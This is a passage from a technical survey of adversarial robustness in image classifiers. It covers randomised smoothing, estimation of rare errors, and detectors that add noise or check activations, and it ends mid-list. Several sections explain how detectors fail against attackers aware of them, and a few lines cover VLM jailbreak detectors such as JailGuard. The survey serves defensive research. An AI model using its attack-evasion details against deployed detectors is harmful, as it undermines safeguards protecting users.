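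Sutton and colleagues found little benefit on CIFAR-10 from training with random shifts of up to 0.5 per pixel value. Their networks were still vulnerable on 74–99% of correctly classified test images, and accuracy fell. However, the researchers counted any successful attack up to a length of 5, so this share can stay high even when the boundary moves away from the images. The average length of a successful attack roughly doubled for birds and cats, from 0.37 to 0.71, but roughly halved for cars and birds, from 1.35 to 0.65.

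### Randomised smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee against adversarial perturbations, but only for a different classifier. In randomised smoothing, the original network labels many noisy copies of an image, and the new, smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the original network returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation shorter than

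R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the proof, an attacker moves the image, and all the noisy copies move with it. The attacker wants as many copies as possible to be misclassified. Of all the error sets consistent with the original vote, the worst is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's move. After a move of length δ, the top class still gets at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ) of the votes. With two classes, it keeps its majority as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because the half-space is the worst case, the guarantee holds for a network with any decision boundary.

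If all 2,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1 receive the label "cat", p_A is at least 0.9985 with 95% confidence, and R is about 0.30. At that confidence, the test guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within 0.30 of the photograph, whatever the shape of the boundary. For the original network, the same test excluded only a flat boundary within that distance. The original network could still have a tiny pocket of errors right next to the photograph, which would hardly affect the vote but could be used by an attacker against that network.

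The guarantee comes at a cost in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report these approximate results for ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Guaranteed radius | Correct without perturbation | Correct with guarantee | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A perturbation of length 1.0 can change 1,000 pixel values by about 8/255 each, so these radii are small for a photograph with 150,528 values.

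The number of samples that randomised smoothing requires depends on the ratio of the desired radius to σ, and the dimension does not appear in the formula. Sutton and colleagues nevertheless cite it as an example of a method that would need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. Their criticism applies to finding an adversarial example of the original network with noise not much longer than the attack, which smoothing doesn't need to do.

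### Estimating very small error rates

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the classifier rarely errs on noisy images. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. For an error rate of 10⁻⁸, that means running the classifier ten billion times on noisy copies of a single image. Ford and colleagues calculate that, under the half-space model, even at σ = 0.6 the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away.

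Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce the work with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting. It uses a score for each noisy copy, which is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. A copy is an error when its score reaches zero. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of noisy copies and keep the fraction with the highest scores, for example the top 10%.
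2. Duplicate the survivors to restore the original number, then move each one at random, rejecting moves that drop its score below the current cut-off. The moves are chosen so that the copies still follow the noise distribution above the cut-off.
3. Repeat with a higher cut-off until it reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that passed each stage.

If 10% of the copies pass each of eight stages, the estimated error rate is 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 copies and 100 moves per copy between stages, this takes about 700,000 runs of the classifier. Because the copies are related to one another, the estimate is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent draws at each stage. The method also produces examples of the errors.

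If there are no errors, the cut-off never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. A reported rate of zero is statistical evidence that errors are very rare, but not proof that none exist. The search also depends on the scores rising as inputs get closer to an error, so it could miss an isolated pocket of errors surrounded by confident correct answers.

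Other methods estimate how often rare errors occur by first locating the most likely ones. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applied this approach to a small MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons. The procedure finds the most probable error, removes a half-space containing it, then repeats the search on what remains. The number of errors found this way was huge, so a single half-space doesn't describe all the errors, even for a network this small. It may still give a good estimate of the distance to the nearest error.

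A calculation can sometimes replace sampling. *PROVEN* (2018) adapted methods for proving that no errors occur within a given distance of an input, using them to prove that errors under random noise are rare. Allowing even a small probability of error let it give guarantees for much larger perturbations.

### Recent work on probabilistic robustness

Researchers now often treat a low error rate under noise as a goal in itself. Probabilistic robustness is their term for the probability that a classifier answers correctly under random perturbations. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes it as more practical than a worst-case standard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between average-case and worst-case performance that tolerates errors on a small share of perturbations. Tolerating those errors makes sense for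 sensor noise, which isn't chosen to cause them, but an attacker can succeed by finding a single perturbation that causes an error.

Some of this work proposes ways to measure the risk. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the noise distribution is unknown. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box and estimate a limit that its mean squared error will probably stay below for a given amount of noise.

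Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it can be simplified to

probability of an error ≤ average loss under noise / smallest loss of any error.

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. When the network is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.0069 under noise therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 1%, but this bound doesn't limit how close the nearest error is to the original input. The researchers used the bound to derive a form of adversarial training that gives less weight to the most extreme examples, and it consistently improved probabilistic robustness.

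*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 models, measuring probabilistic robustness and accuracy under attack. The table shows three versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount up to the stated limit, and the noise columns include only images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
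|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% |

All three networks look robust under mild noise, although PGD defeats two of them almost completely. Stronger noise separates the networks better, but the one trained on noise still does much better than the ordinary one, even though it is about as vulnerable to PGD. Training on noise mostly improved robustness to noise, while adversarial training improved robustness to both noise and PGD.

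The half-space model shows why mild noise reveals so little here. For 89.82% of the images that the ordinary network labels correctly, noise of up to 0.03 per value caused errors at most 1% of the time. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.017 per value, so an error rate of 1% or less rules out only flat boundaries within 0.04 of the image. But an attacker with the same limit per value can make a perturbation up to 1.66 long.

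## Does adding noise expose an adversarial input?

Some detectors add noise to every input and measure how much the classifier's output changes. This exposes most adversarial examples from attackers who don't expect it. Examples from some attacks are less stable under noise than ordinary images, while examples from others are more stable, so no single response identifies them all.

### Voting among noisy copies

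Region-based classification gives an input the label that the classifier most often assigns to noisy copies of it. Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of vote, but here the aim is to recover the original label of an adversarial image. If the vote differs from the classifier's label for the input without added noise, the input may be adversarial.

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling and colleagues found that this vote correctly labeled 91.3% of DeepFool examples and 90.2% of Carlini–Wagner examples with κ at 0. It correctly labeled only 14.6% of Carlini–Wagner examples with κ at 20, and none of the PGD examples.

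These rates vary with how far each attack moves its examples past the decision boundary. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0 stop just past it, while PGD and Carlini–Wagner with κ = 20 go much farther.

Distance to the boundary can't fully explain why a vote over noisy copies recovers the right label. If the boundary were flat, noise would be as likely to push an adversarial example away from it as towards it, so an example just past the boundary would keep its wrong label in slightly more than half of the copies. The vote can recover the right label only if the right class fills most of the space around the example, which means that the example lies in a narrow pocket of errors.

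In a simple model, whether noise restores the right label depends on both the pocket's shape and the example's distance from its boundaries. Suppose k mutually perpendicular flat boundaries enclose the pocket, each at distance b from the example, and everything outside belongs to the right class. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then leaves a copy inside the pocket with probability Φ(b/σ)ᵏ. With one boundary, this probability is never below one half, so the right class can't win the vote. With two boundaries, the right class wins only if b is less than about 0.55σ, and with 50, only if b is less than about 2.2σ.

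Most of the Carlini–Wagner examples with κ = 20 still fooled the classifier under the vote, although nearly all of them had failed under compression. Placing an example far past the decision boundary therefore protects it mainly against noise.

Carlini objects that *DEEPSEC* tested every defence with attacks computed against an undefended classifier. The recovery rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the vote. He also found that faulty code weakened the attacks. That flaw is unlikely to explain the result for PGD, because a stronger PGD attack would probably be no easier to undo.

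### Which way the logits move

Noise can move a classifier's scores towards the original class without changing the label. Roth and colleagues built a detector on this smaller effect. It needs access only to the logits, and it works as follows:

1. Take the predicted class y and some other class z, and compute the log-odds between them, f(x) = (logit of z) − (logit of y). This is negative, because y has the highest logit.
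2. Add noise η to the input and record the change, g = f(x + η) − f(x). A positive value means that the noise moved the scores towards z.
3. Standardise the change for this pair of classes. Subtract the average change that noise causes in ordinary training images of class y, and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Average the standardised change over many draws of noise.
5. Subtract a threshold specific to the pair. If the result is zero or more for any class z, flag the input as adversarial.
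6. To correct the label of a flagged input, choose the class z that exceeds its threshold by the most.

Standardisation matters because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. Noise may often move a dog image towards the cat class but rarely towards the ship class, so the same raw change can be normal for dog and cat but suspicious for dog and ship.

Suppose a network labels an image "dog", and adding noise raises the log-odds of "cat" by 0.30 on average. For ordinary dog images, the average rise is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the standardised change is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 2.5. The log-odds of "ship" rise by 0.04, compared with 0.02 for ordinary dog images, again with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the standardised change is 0.2. If the threshold is 2 for both classes, only "cat" exceeds it, and the detector flags the image and changes its label to "cat".

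Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and two-valued noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each combination of noise type and strength, and decided whether to flag the input by a vote across the combinations. The best single combination, with fewer copies, worked almost as well and was about ten times faster.

The detector was tested on PGD examples with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, the smallest limits at which almost all attacks succeeded.

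| Images | Network | Ordinary images flagged | PGD examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

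The often-quoted result of 99% detection at about 1% false alarms holds for only the best of the three CIFAR-10 networks and for every ImageNet network except Inception V3, which had more false alarms. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Roth and colleagues describe the test as independent of the attack, but they set its thresholds on a held-out mixture of ordinary and adversarial images.

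A refined correction step, which trains a small classifier on the standardised changes, raised the WideResNet's accuracy on PGD examples from 2.6% to 92.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 points, to 96.0%.

The detector also worked on attacks that the correction step had not been trained on. For the 7-layer network, it flagged 96.1% of examples from an L2 version of PGD, with 1.0% false alarms, and 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner examples, with 4.8% false alarms. Detection fell to between 71% and 81% on the three CIFAR-10 networks when the attacker knew about the test.

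This test, like the vote, depends on curved boundaries. In a linear classifier, zero-mean noise leaves the average log-odds unchanged for both ordinary and adversarial images. Roth and colleagues therefore examined the space around adversarial examples. They averaged the probability of the original class over random directions perpendicular to the perturbation and found that the original class surrounds the adversarial example on most sides. They call the region where the wrong class wins an "adversarial cone".

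They also found that PGD examples were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than ordinary images, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This ruled out the simpler explanation that adversarial examples lie closer to a boundary.

Adding noise to PGD examples raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other rival to the predicted class, but on average the original class never became the most probable. This agrees with the *DEEPSEC* result that voting recovers no PGD examples. Even when voting fails, the faster rise in probability identifies the original class.

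### Stable under noise and close to a boundary

An attacker can make an adversarial example more stable by moving it deeper into the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to turn this into a way of catching the attacker, by requiring every input to meet two criteria:

- **Stability under noise.** The detector adds Gaussian noise and sums the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. It rejects the input if this sum is too large.
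- **Closeness to a boundary.** The detector runs a gradient-based attack on the input and counts the steps needed to change the label. It rejects the input if this takes too many steps. One version of the test aims at a randomly chosen class, and another accepts any other class.

Ordinary photographs can meet both criteria because random noise is much less effective at changing the predicted class than a perturbation of the same length aimed at the boundary. An adversarial example that has barely crossed the boundary meets the second criterion but tends to fail the first, since noise easily returns it to the original class. If the attacker moves it farther past the boundary to withstand noise, it tends to fail the second.

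The two criteria would not conflict if boundaries were flat. In the toy network, the cat photograph lies 1.44 from the boundary with "dog", so an attacker who moves it 2.88 in the right direction places it 1.44 beyond the boundary. If we ignore the ship class, noise changes the altered image's probabilities as much as it changed the original's, and a gradient attack needs as many steps to cross back, so the altered image passes both tests. The detector therefore relies on adversarial examples lying in narrow pockets, where they must lie deeper than ordinary images to be equally stable.

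Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-101, using attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. Feature squeezing is an older detector that compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing its colour depth.

| Attack | L-infinity limit | Both criteria | Feature squeezing |
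|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 97.6% | 66.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.03 | 98.1% | 30.4% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | 57.0% | 1.4% |

Larger perturbations were harder to detect, presumably because they let the attack push the input deeper into the wrong class. Roth and colleagues found that their detection rate on CIFAR-10 instead rose with the strength of the attack. This suggests that measuring the size of a change under noise can lead to a different conclusion from measuring its direction.

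An attacker who tries to satisfy both criteria faces a trade-off between them. At a false positive rate of 20%, the noise test caught one version of this attack 58.5% of the time, and the test that aims at a chosen class caught it 20.5% of the time. With a larger step size, the rates were 6.6% and 72.4%. The combined detector caught at least 49% of such attacks on ImageNet, while feature squeezing caught almost none.

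On CIFAR-10, the worst rate was 37.4%. Yu and colleagues explain that this dataset violates both of their assumptions. Their CIFAR-10 network withstood noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and ordinary CIFAR-10 images also lie farther from the boundary. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds per ordinary image, nearly all of it spent searching for a change that would move the image into any other class.

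### The opposite assumption

In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) assume that noise changes the logits of ordinary images more than those of adversarial images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They argue that ordinary images in these datasets lie near decision boundaries, while adversarial images lie far from both the boundaries and the training data. For MNIST, they keep the usual assumption that ordinary images are more stable.

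Their detector adds Gaussian noise to the input once and measures two changes. The first is the sum of the absolute changes in the logits. The second is the change in the attribution map, which scores each pixel's contribution to the classifier's answer. They compute this map with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the input.

The combined detector had an average AUC of 93% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, 80% on a CIFAR-10 VGG network and 79% on an ImageNet ResNet. These averages cover four attacks with an L-infinity limit and an automated version of PGD. On an L2 version of PGD that made very small changes, the AUC was only 59%.

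Bhusal and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, and ran the noise test from Yu and colleagues without the boundary test. The results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet are AUCs.

| Attack | L-infinity limit | Change in probabilities (Yu and colleagues' noise test) | Change in logits | Change in attribution | Logits and attribution together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 72% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
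| FGSM | 64/255 | 83% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.15 | 82% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| BIM | 8/255 | 16% | 9% | 83% | 77% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 14% | 13% | 88% | 85% |
| PGD | 64/255 | 14% | 8% | 98% | 98% |

The change in probabilities and the change in logits both separate adversarial from ordinary images quite well for every attack shown, but the direction of the difference for FGSM and Carlini–Wagner is opposite to that for BIM and PGD. A detector with a fixed rule would catch one group and rate the other as less likely to be adversarial than ordinary images.

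It is not entirely clear whether noise affects ordinary or adversarial images more. Bhusal and colleagues say their detector flags changes above a threshold, yet they also report that ordinary CIFAR-10 images change more than adversarial ones. If the logit score has the same direction for all attacks, their assumption about logits can hold for only one of the two groups.

The combined detector works on CIFAR-10 because of the change in attribution, but that change doesn't have a fixed direction either. On the ImageNet ResNet, the change in attribution had an AUC of 13–23% for PGD, while the change in logits reached 78–83%.

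### Attack, noise level or quantity measured?

The attack matters, because the direction reverses in the table while the classifier, the noise and the score stay the same. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ in how adversarial images relate to the training data, but that can't explain a reversal within CIFAR-10.

A stronger attack can also reverse the direction, taking the AUC below 50%. For PGD on the ImageNet ResNet, the AUC of the noise test from Yu and colleagues fell from 57% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 to 27% at 16/255, 5% at 32/255 and 2% at 64/255. On MNIST, it fell from 92% to 11% over the same range. The AUC also fell, from 58% to 11%, when Bhusal and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 100 for the CIFAR-10 VGG network.

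They describe this test in one place as flagging small changes, but they ran the code that Yu and colleagues published, which rejects large ones. Under that rule, the falling AUC means that stronger attacks produce examples that are more stable than ordinary images.

In a classifier with two classes and a linear score, small amounts of noise change the probability p of the winning class roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), so the change shrinks as that class's lead grows.

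| Input | Lead in logits | Winning probability | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| Adversarial, barely past the boundary | 0.4 | 60% | 0.240 |
| Adversarial, deep in the wrong class | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The same noise changes the probabilities of the shallow adversarial example more than twice as much as those of the ordinary image, and those of the deep one over 2,000 times less. This matches the pattern in the tests, since FGSM takes one step and Carlini–Wagner with no confidence margin stops near the boundary, while PGD and BIM keep taking steps past it. The logits would change by the same amount for all three inputs, so a detector that measures those changes depends on how steep and curved a real network is at each point.

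The noise level also matters, and the two groups chose very different levels. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01, to leave ordinary images undisturbed. Bhusal and colleagues chose the level that best separated ordinary from adversarial images, which was 0.15 for an image that uses the full range of pixel values. Yu and colleagues' noise is about a third as long as the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255, while Bhusal and colleagues' is almost five times as long as that perturbation.

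Choosing the noise in this way also requires adversarial examples, although Bhusal and colleagues present the detector as needing none. The noise they chose for MNIST was 0.005, 30 times weaker than for CIFAR-10, so the difference they found between the datasets could be partly due to the noise.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, provide the most direct evidence on noise level. They added uniform noise to images and measured how far CLIP's embedding (the list of numbers it uses to represent an image) moved relative to its length. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, adversarial examples made with PGD moved less than ordinary images. With stronger noise, their movement rose disproportionately and exceeded that of ordinary images. The researchers call this pattern "false stability".

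Uniform noise of up to 4/255 has a standard deviation of 0.009, close to the 0.01 that Yu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. False stability would explain the low AUC of their noise test for PGD on that dataset. Under the much stronger noise in *PASA*, PGD examples could well move more than ordinary images. This explanation is likely but not established, because the measurements come from different models.

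Strong noise can also reverse the effect of high confidence. If the noise is enough to change the label, an example with a probability near 100% can have the largest drop in probability. Yu and colleagues designed their attack to avoid excessive confidence for this reason.

The third difference is between the size of a change and its direction. Suppose noise raises one image's log-odds by 2 in half of the draws and lowers them by 2 in the other half, but raises a second image's log-odds by 1 in every draw. The average size of the change is larger for the first image, at 2 compared with 1, but a detector that takes direction into account would register a shift only in the second, because the first image's changes average to zero.

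An adversarial example can therefore be more stable than an ordinary image by one measure and still move consistently towards its original class. This may be why the test by Roth and colleagues detected both PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples without a change of sign, while the tests based on size gave opposite results for the two attacks. None of these papers varies the attack, the noise and the score one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. But the results reverse between attacks even when the classifier and noise level stay the same, so the attack alone is enough to produce the conflict.

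### Comparing answers across altered copies

Xing and colleagues used false stability as part of a defence. If random noise moves the embedding by less than 20% of its length, a threshold derived from ordinary images, the system treats the image as suspect. It then changes each value in the image by up to 4/255 to push the embedding away from where it started, and classifies the result. Because the system flags only unusually stable images, it would not flag an adversarial example that small noise disturbs easily.

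Newer detectors extend the idea to vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes ten altered copies of each image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and compressing, rather than by adding noise.

The detector first compares the image's embedding with those of the copies. If they are similar enough on average, it accepts the image, and the model answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. Most ordinary images therefore skip the later stages by design, and the 95% figure does not measure how many adversarial images also pass.

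For the remaining images, the model writes a caption for the original and for each copy, and the detector compares the captions. This second test comes from JailGuard, an earlier detector of attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. It has four steps:

1. Convert each caption into a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity between every pair of captions.
2. Divide each caption's similarities by their total, so that they form a probability distribution.
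3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every two distributions, a measure of how much one differs from the other.
4. Flag the image if any divergence exceeds a threshold.

If ten captions mention a stop sign and one describes parked cars, the odd caption's pattern of similarities differs from the others', and its divergences are large. This step clears only about another 1% of ordinary images. When an image fails both tests, a larger language model combines the captions, keeping details that most of them share and dropping those that appear only once or twice.

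The last step resembles region-based voting, but with descriptions instead of class labels. SmoothVLM, an older method, is even closer to a vote. Kadvil and colleagues describe it as picking a random answer from the largest group of similar answers. Such methods work only if the model recovers the true content from most of the altered copies. In *DEEPSEC*, this happened for shallow attacks but not for deep ones.

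*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses stability as one signal among several. Its detector measures how strongly an image matches a set of general text prompts, how these matches relate to one another, how far they differ from those of ordinary images, and how much they change when the image is slightly altered. A small classifier then combines the measurements. The detector therefore doesn't have to rely on stability alone, which matters if the attack determines whether adversarial images are more or less stable than ordinary ones.

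Another variant changes the question instead of the image. *PDA* (2026) rephrases the question in several ways, breaks each version into simpler questions, and combines the answers, giving less weight to inconsistent ones. In its published examples, the attack misleads the model on some phrasings, but most still support the right answer. Because the perturbation is the same in every query, this tests whether the attack still works when the wording changes, not when noise is added.

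## Can detectors tell an adversarial perturbation from random noise of the same size?

Some detectors can, at least when the attacker doesn't know about them. The best evidence comes from detectors that examine a classifier's internal activations. Other detectors flag many noisy photographs as attacks. Some studies compare adversarial images only with clean ones, so they don't show whether their detectors make this mistake.

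### Three comparisons

A detector that only measures how grainy an image is may separate adversarial images from clean ones very well, but it would also flag a photograph taken in poor light. To test a detector for this problem, researchers need noise-matched controls and three comparisons, each with its own AUC.

| Adversarial against clean | Adversarial against control | Control against clean | Interpretation |
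|---|---|---|---|
| High | About 50% | High | The detector responds to any disturbance of this size |
| High | High | About 50% | It responds to something that random noise lacks |
| High | High | Above 50% | It responds to both, but more strongly to attacks |
| High | Below 50% | High | It rates noise as more suspicious than the attack |

Some researchers pool clean images and noisy controls and report a single AUC. If there are equally many of each, the pooled AUC is the average of the first two columns. A perfect grain detector would score 100% against clean images and 50% against controls, for a pooled AUC of 75%. Because the AUC against clean images can't exceed 100%, a pooled AUC of A means the AUC against controls is at least 2A − 100%.

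### What could give the perturbation away

A detector receives only the altered image, so it cannot subtract the original to inspect the perturbation. A pixel value of 0.53, for example, might be an original 0.50 raised by 0.03 or an original 0.56 lowered by 0.03.

An adversarial perturbation differs from random noise of the same size mainly in its alignment with the classifier's gradient. A detector can compute the gradient at the image it receives, but it can't measure the alignment without knowing the perturbation. It has to look for effects of this alignment, such as activations that are unusual for the predicted class or a label that doesn't fit the image.

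A detector could also use pixel statistics. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, while Gaussian noise changes some values a lot and others hardly at all. A detector could use this difference to tell the two apart even if their L2 lengths were equal, without any information about the classifier.

A stricter control would keep the pixel pattern but remove most of the alignment, for example by adding an adversarial perturbation to a different photograph, as appliedAI did when testing LPIPS. If a detector still flags the result, it is probably responding to the pattern.

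### Density, uncertainty and dimension

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested two signals, density and uncertainty, against noisy controls. Density measures how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images from the predicted class. Uncertainty measures how much the classifier's outputs vary over 50 runs, each with a random selection of its units switched off (dropout).

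For FGSM and BIM, the researchers made control images by adding Gaussian noise with the same average L2 norm as the attack's perturbations. For JSMA and a version of Carlini–Wagner that changes few pixels, they set as many randomly chosen pixels as the attack had changed to their minimum or maximum value.

On CIFAR-10, 68.2% of FGSM examples had higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts, and 69.6% had lower density. When BIM continued well past the decision boundary, only 3.6% of its examples had higher uncertainty, but 99.1% had lower density. An adversarial example far past the boundary can look more stable than an ordinary image, as it can in tests that add noise, so a detector that relies on uncertainty alone would miss it.

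Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density can miss adversarial examples that have as many close neighbours as ordinary images. They measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle on an evenly filled plane quadruples the number of points inside, while doubling the radius of a ball in three-dimensional space multiplies it by eight. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates this dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

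LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ].

LID is 3.3 for three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and 0.9 for three at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a higher LID because they lie slightly outside the region that ordinary images occupy and have neighbours from several parts of it.

Their detector computes LID from the activations in every layer, using a batch of 100 ordinary images, and combines the results with logistic regression. Unlike Feinman and colleagues, they also trained the detector on noisy images labelled as non-adversarial. Both groups pooled clean and noisy images for testing. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results and the lowest AUC against noise consistent with each result, assuming equal numbers of clean and noisy images.

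| Attack | Density and uncertainty, pooled AUC | Lowest possible AUC against noise | LID, pooled AUC | Lowest possible AUC against noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.2% | 44.5% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 81.1% | 62.1% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| BIM, continued past it | 95.4% | 90.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| JSMA | 91.5% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 91.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.2% | 84.3% | 98.9% | 97.9% |

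For most of these attacks, the detectors must have separated adversarial images from noise fairly well. Only the FGSM result for density and uncertainty is consistent with chance. Ma and colleagues also plotted LID at the last layer for 100 clean, 100 noisy and 100 Carlini–Wagner images. The clean and noisy scores overlapped almost completely, while the adversarial scores were much higher, as expected of a detector that ignores noise.

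This signal seems to depend on which network the attacker targets. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that LID was ineffective when the attacker computed the adversarial examples on a different network.

Another early detector had random-noise controls on only some datasets. *When Not to Classify* (2017) matched the mean and variance of Gaussian noise to those of FGSM perturbations, but added no noise to CIFAR-10 images because colour images are "intrinsically" noisy. The noise already in those images doesn't show how the detector responds to added noise.

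### An ensemble that flags noise

In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) trained five networks to classify clean images correctly and to disagree about randomly perturbed ones. They hoped the networks would also disagree about adversarial examples.

Each of the five networks ranks the classes, starting from 0 for the most likely. The detector adds up the ranks for each class and takes the lowest total as the level of disagreement. If all five networks rank "cat" first, the total for "cat" is 0. If three rank it first and two rank it fourth, the total is 6. On CIFAR-10, the detector flags an image if the lowest total is above 5.

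The table shows how often the ensemble flagged each kind of image and the average L2 length of the perturbation. Except in the last row, the attacks used the ensemble's own networks but were not designed to avoid detection.

| Images | MNIST: flagged | MNIST: length | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| Random noise | 30.4% | 1.6 | 39.2% | 0.6 |
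| FGSM | 99.8% | 2.8 | 99.8% | 1.7 |
| BIM | 99.7% | 2.4 | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 0.9 | 42.6% | 0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.7% | 2.5 | 68.1% | 2.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, attacker unaware of the ensemble | 3.4% | 2.2 | 6.4% | 1.3 |

In Bagnall and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, random noise raised the ensemble's false positive rate from 4.6% to 39.2%. The ensemble still classified 76.9% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 81.6% of the clean ones. The noise was about a third as long as the FGSM perturbations. Noise of equal length would probably have caused even more false alarms, but they didn't use stronger noise because it caused many misclassifications.

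The ensemble detector responds to more than noise. DeepFool's CIFAR-10 perturbations were about a twentieth as long as the noise, yet the ensemble flagged them slightly more often. DeepFool's examples lie just past a decision boundary, where the ensemble's networks are likely to disagree. But the ensemble flagged noisy images six times as often as Carlini–Wagner examples from an attacker who didn't know about the detector.

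### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks, wrongly flags 4% of ordinary images, and receives one attack per 1,000 inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 attacks and 3,996 ordinary images, so only 2.3% of the images it flags are attacks.

Noisy images can make this worse. If a tenth of the ordinary images are noisy and the detector flags 39.2% of those, as the ensemble did on CIFAR-10, they produce 3,916 false alarms. The other ordinary images produce 3,596, and the share of alarms that are real falls to 1.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the overall false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

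This problem does not show up on a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The same detector would raise 95 real alarms and four false ones on 100 images of each kind, so 96% of its alarms would be real.

### Rebuilding the image

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*, looked for a mismatch between the picture and its label. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it, given a class. It works as follows:

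1. Train the autoencoder on clean images with their correct classes.
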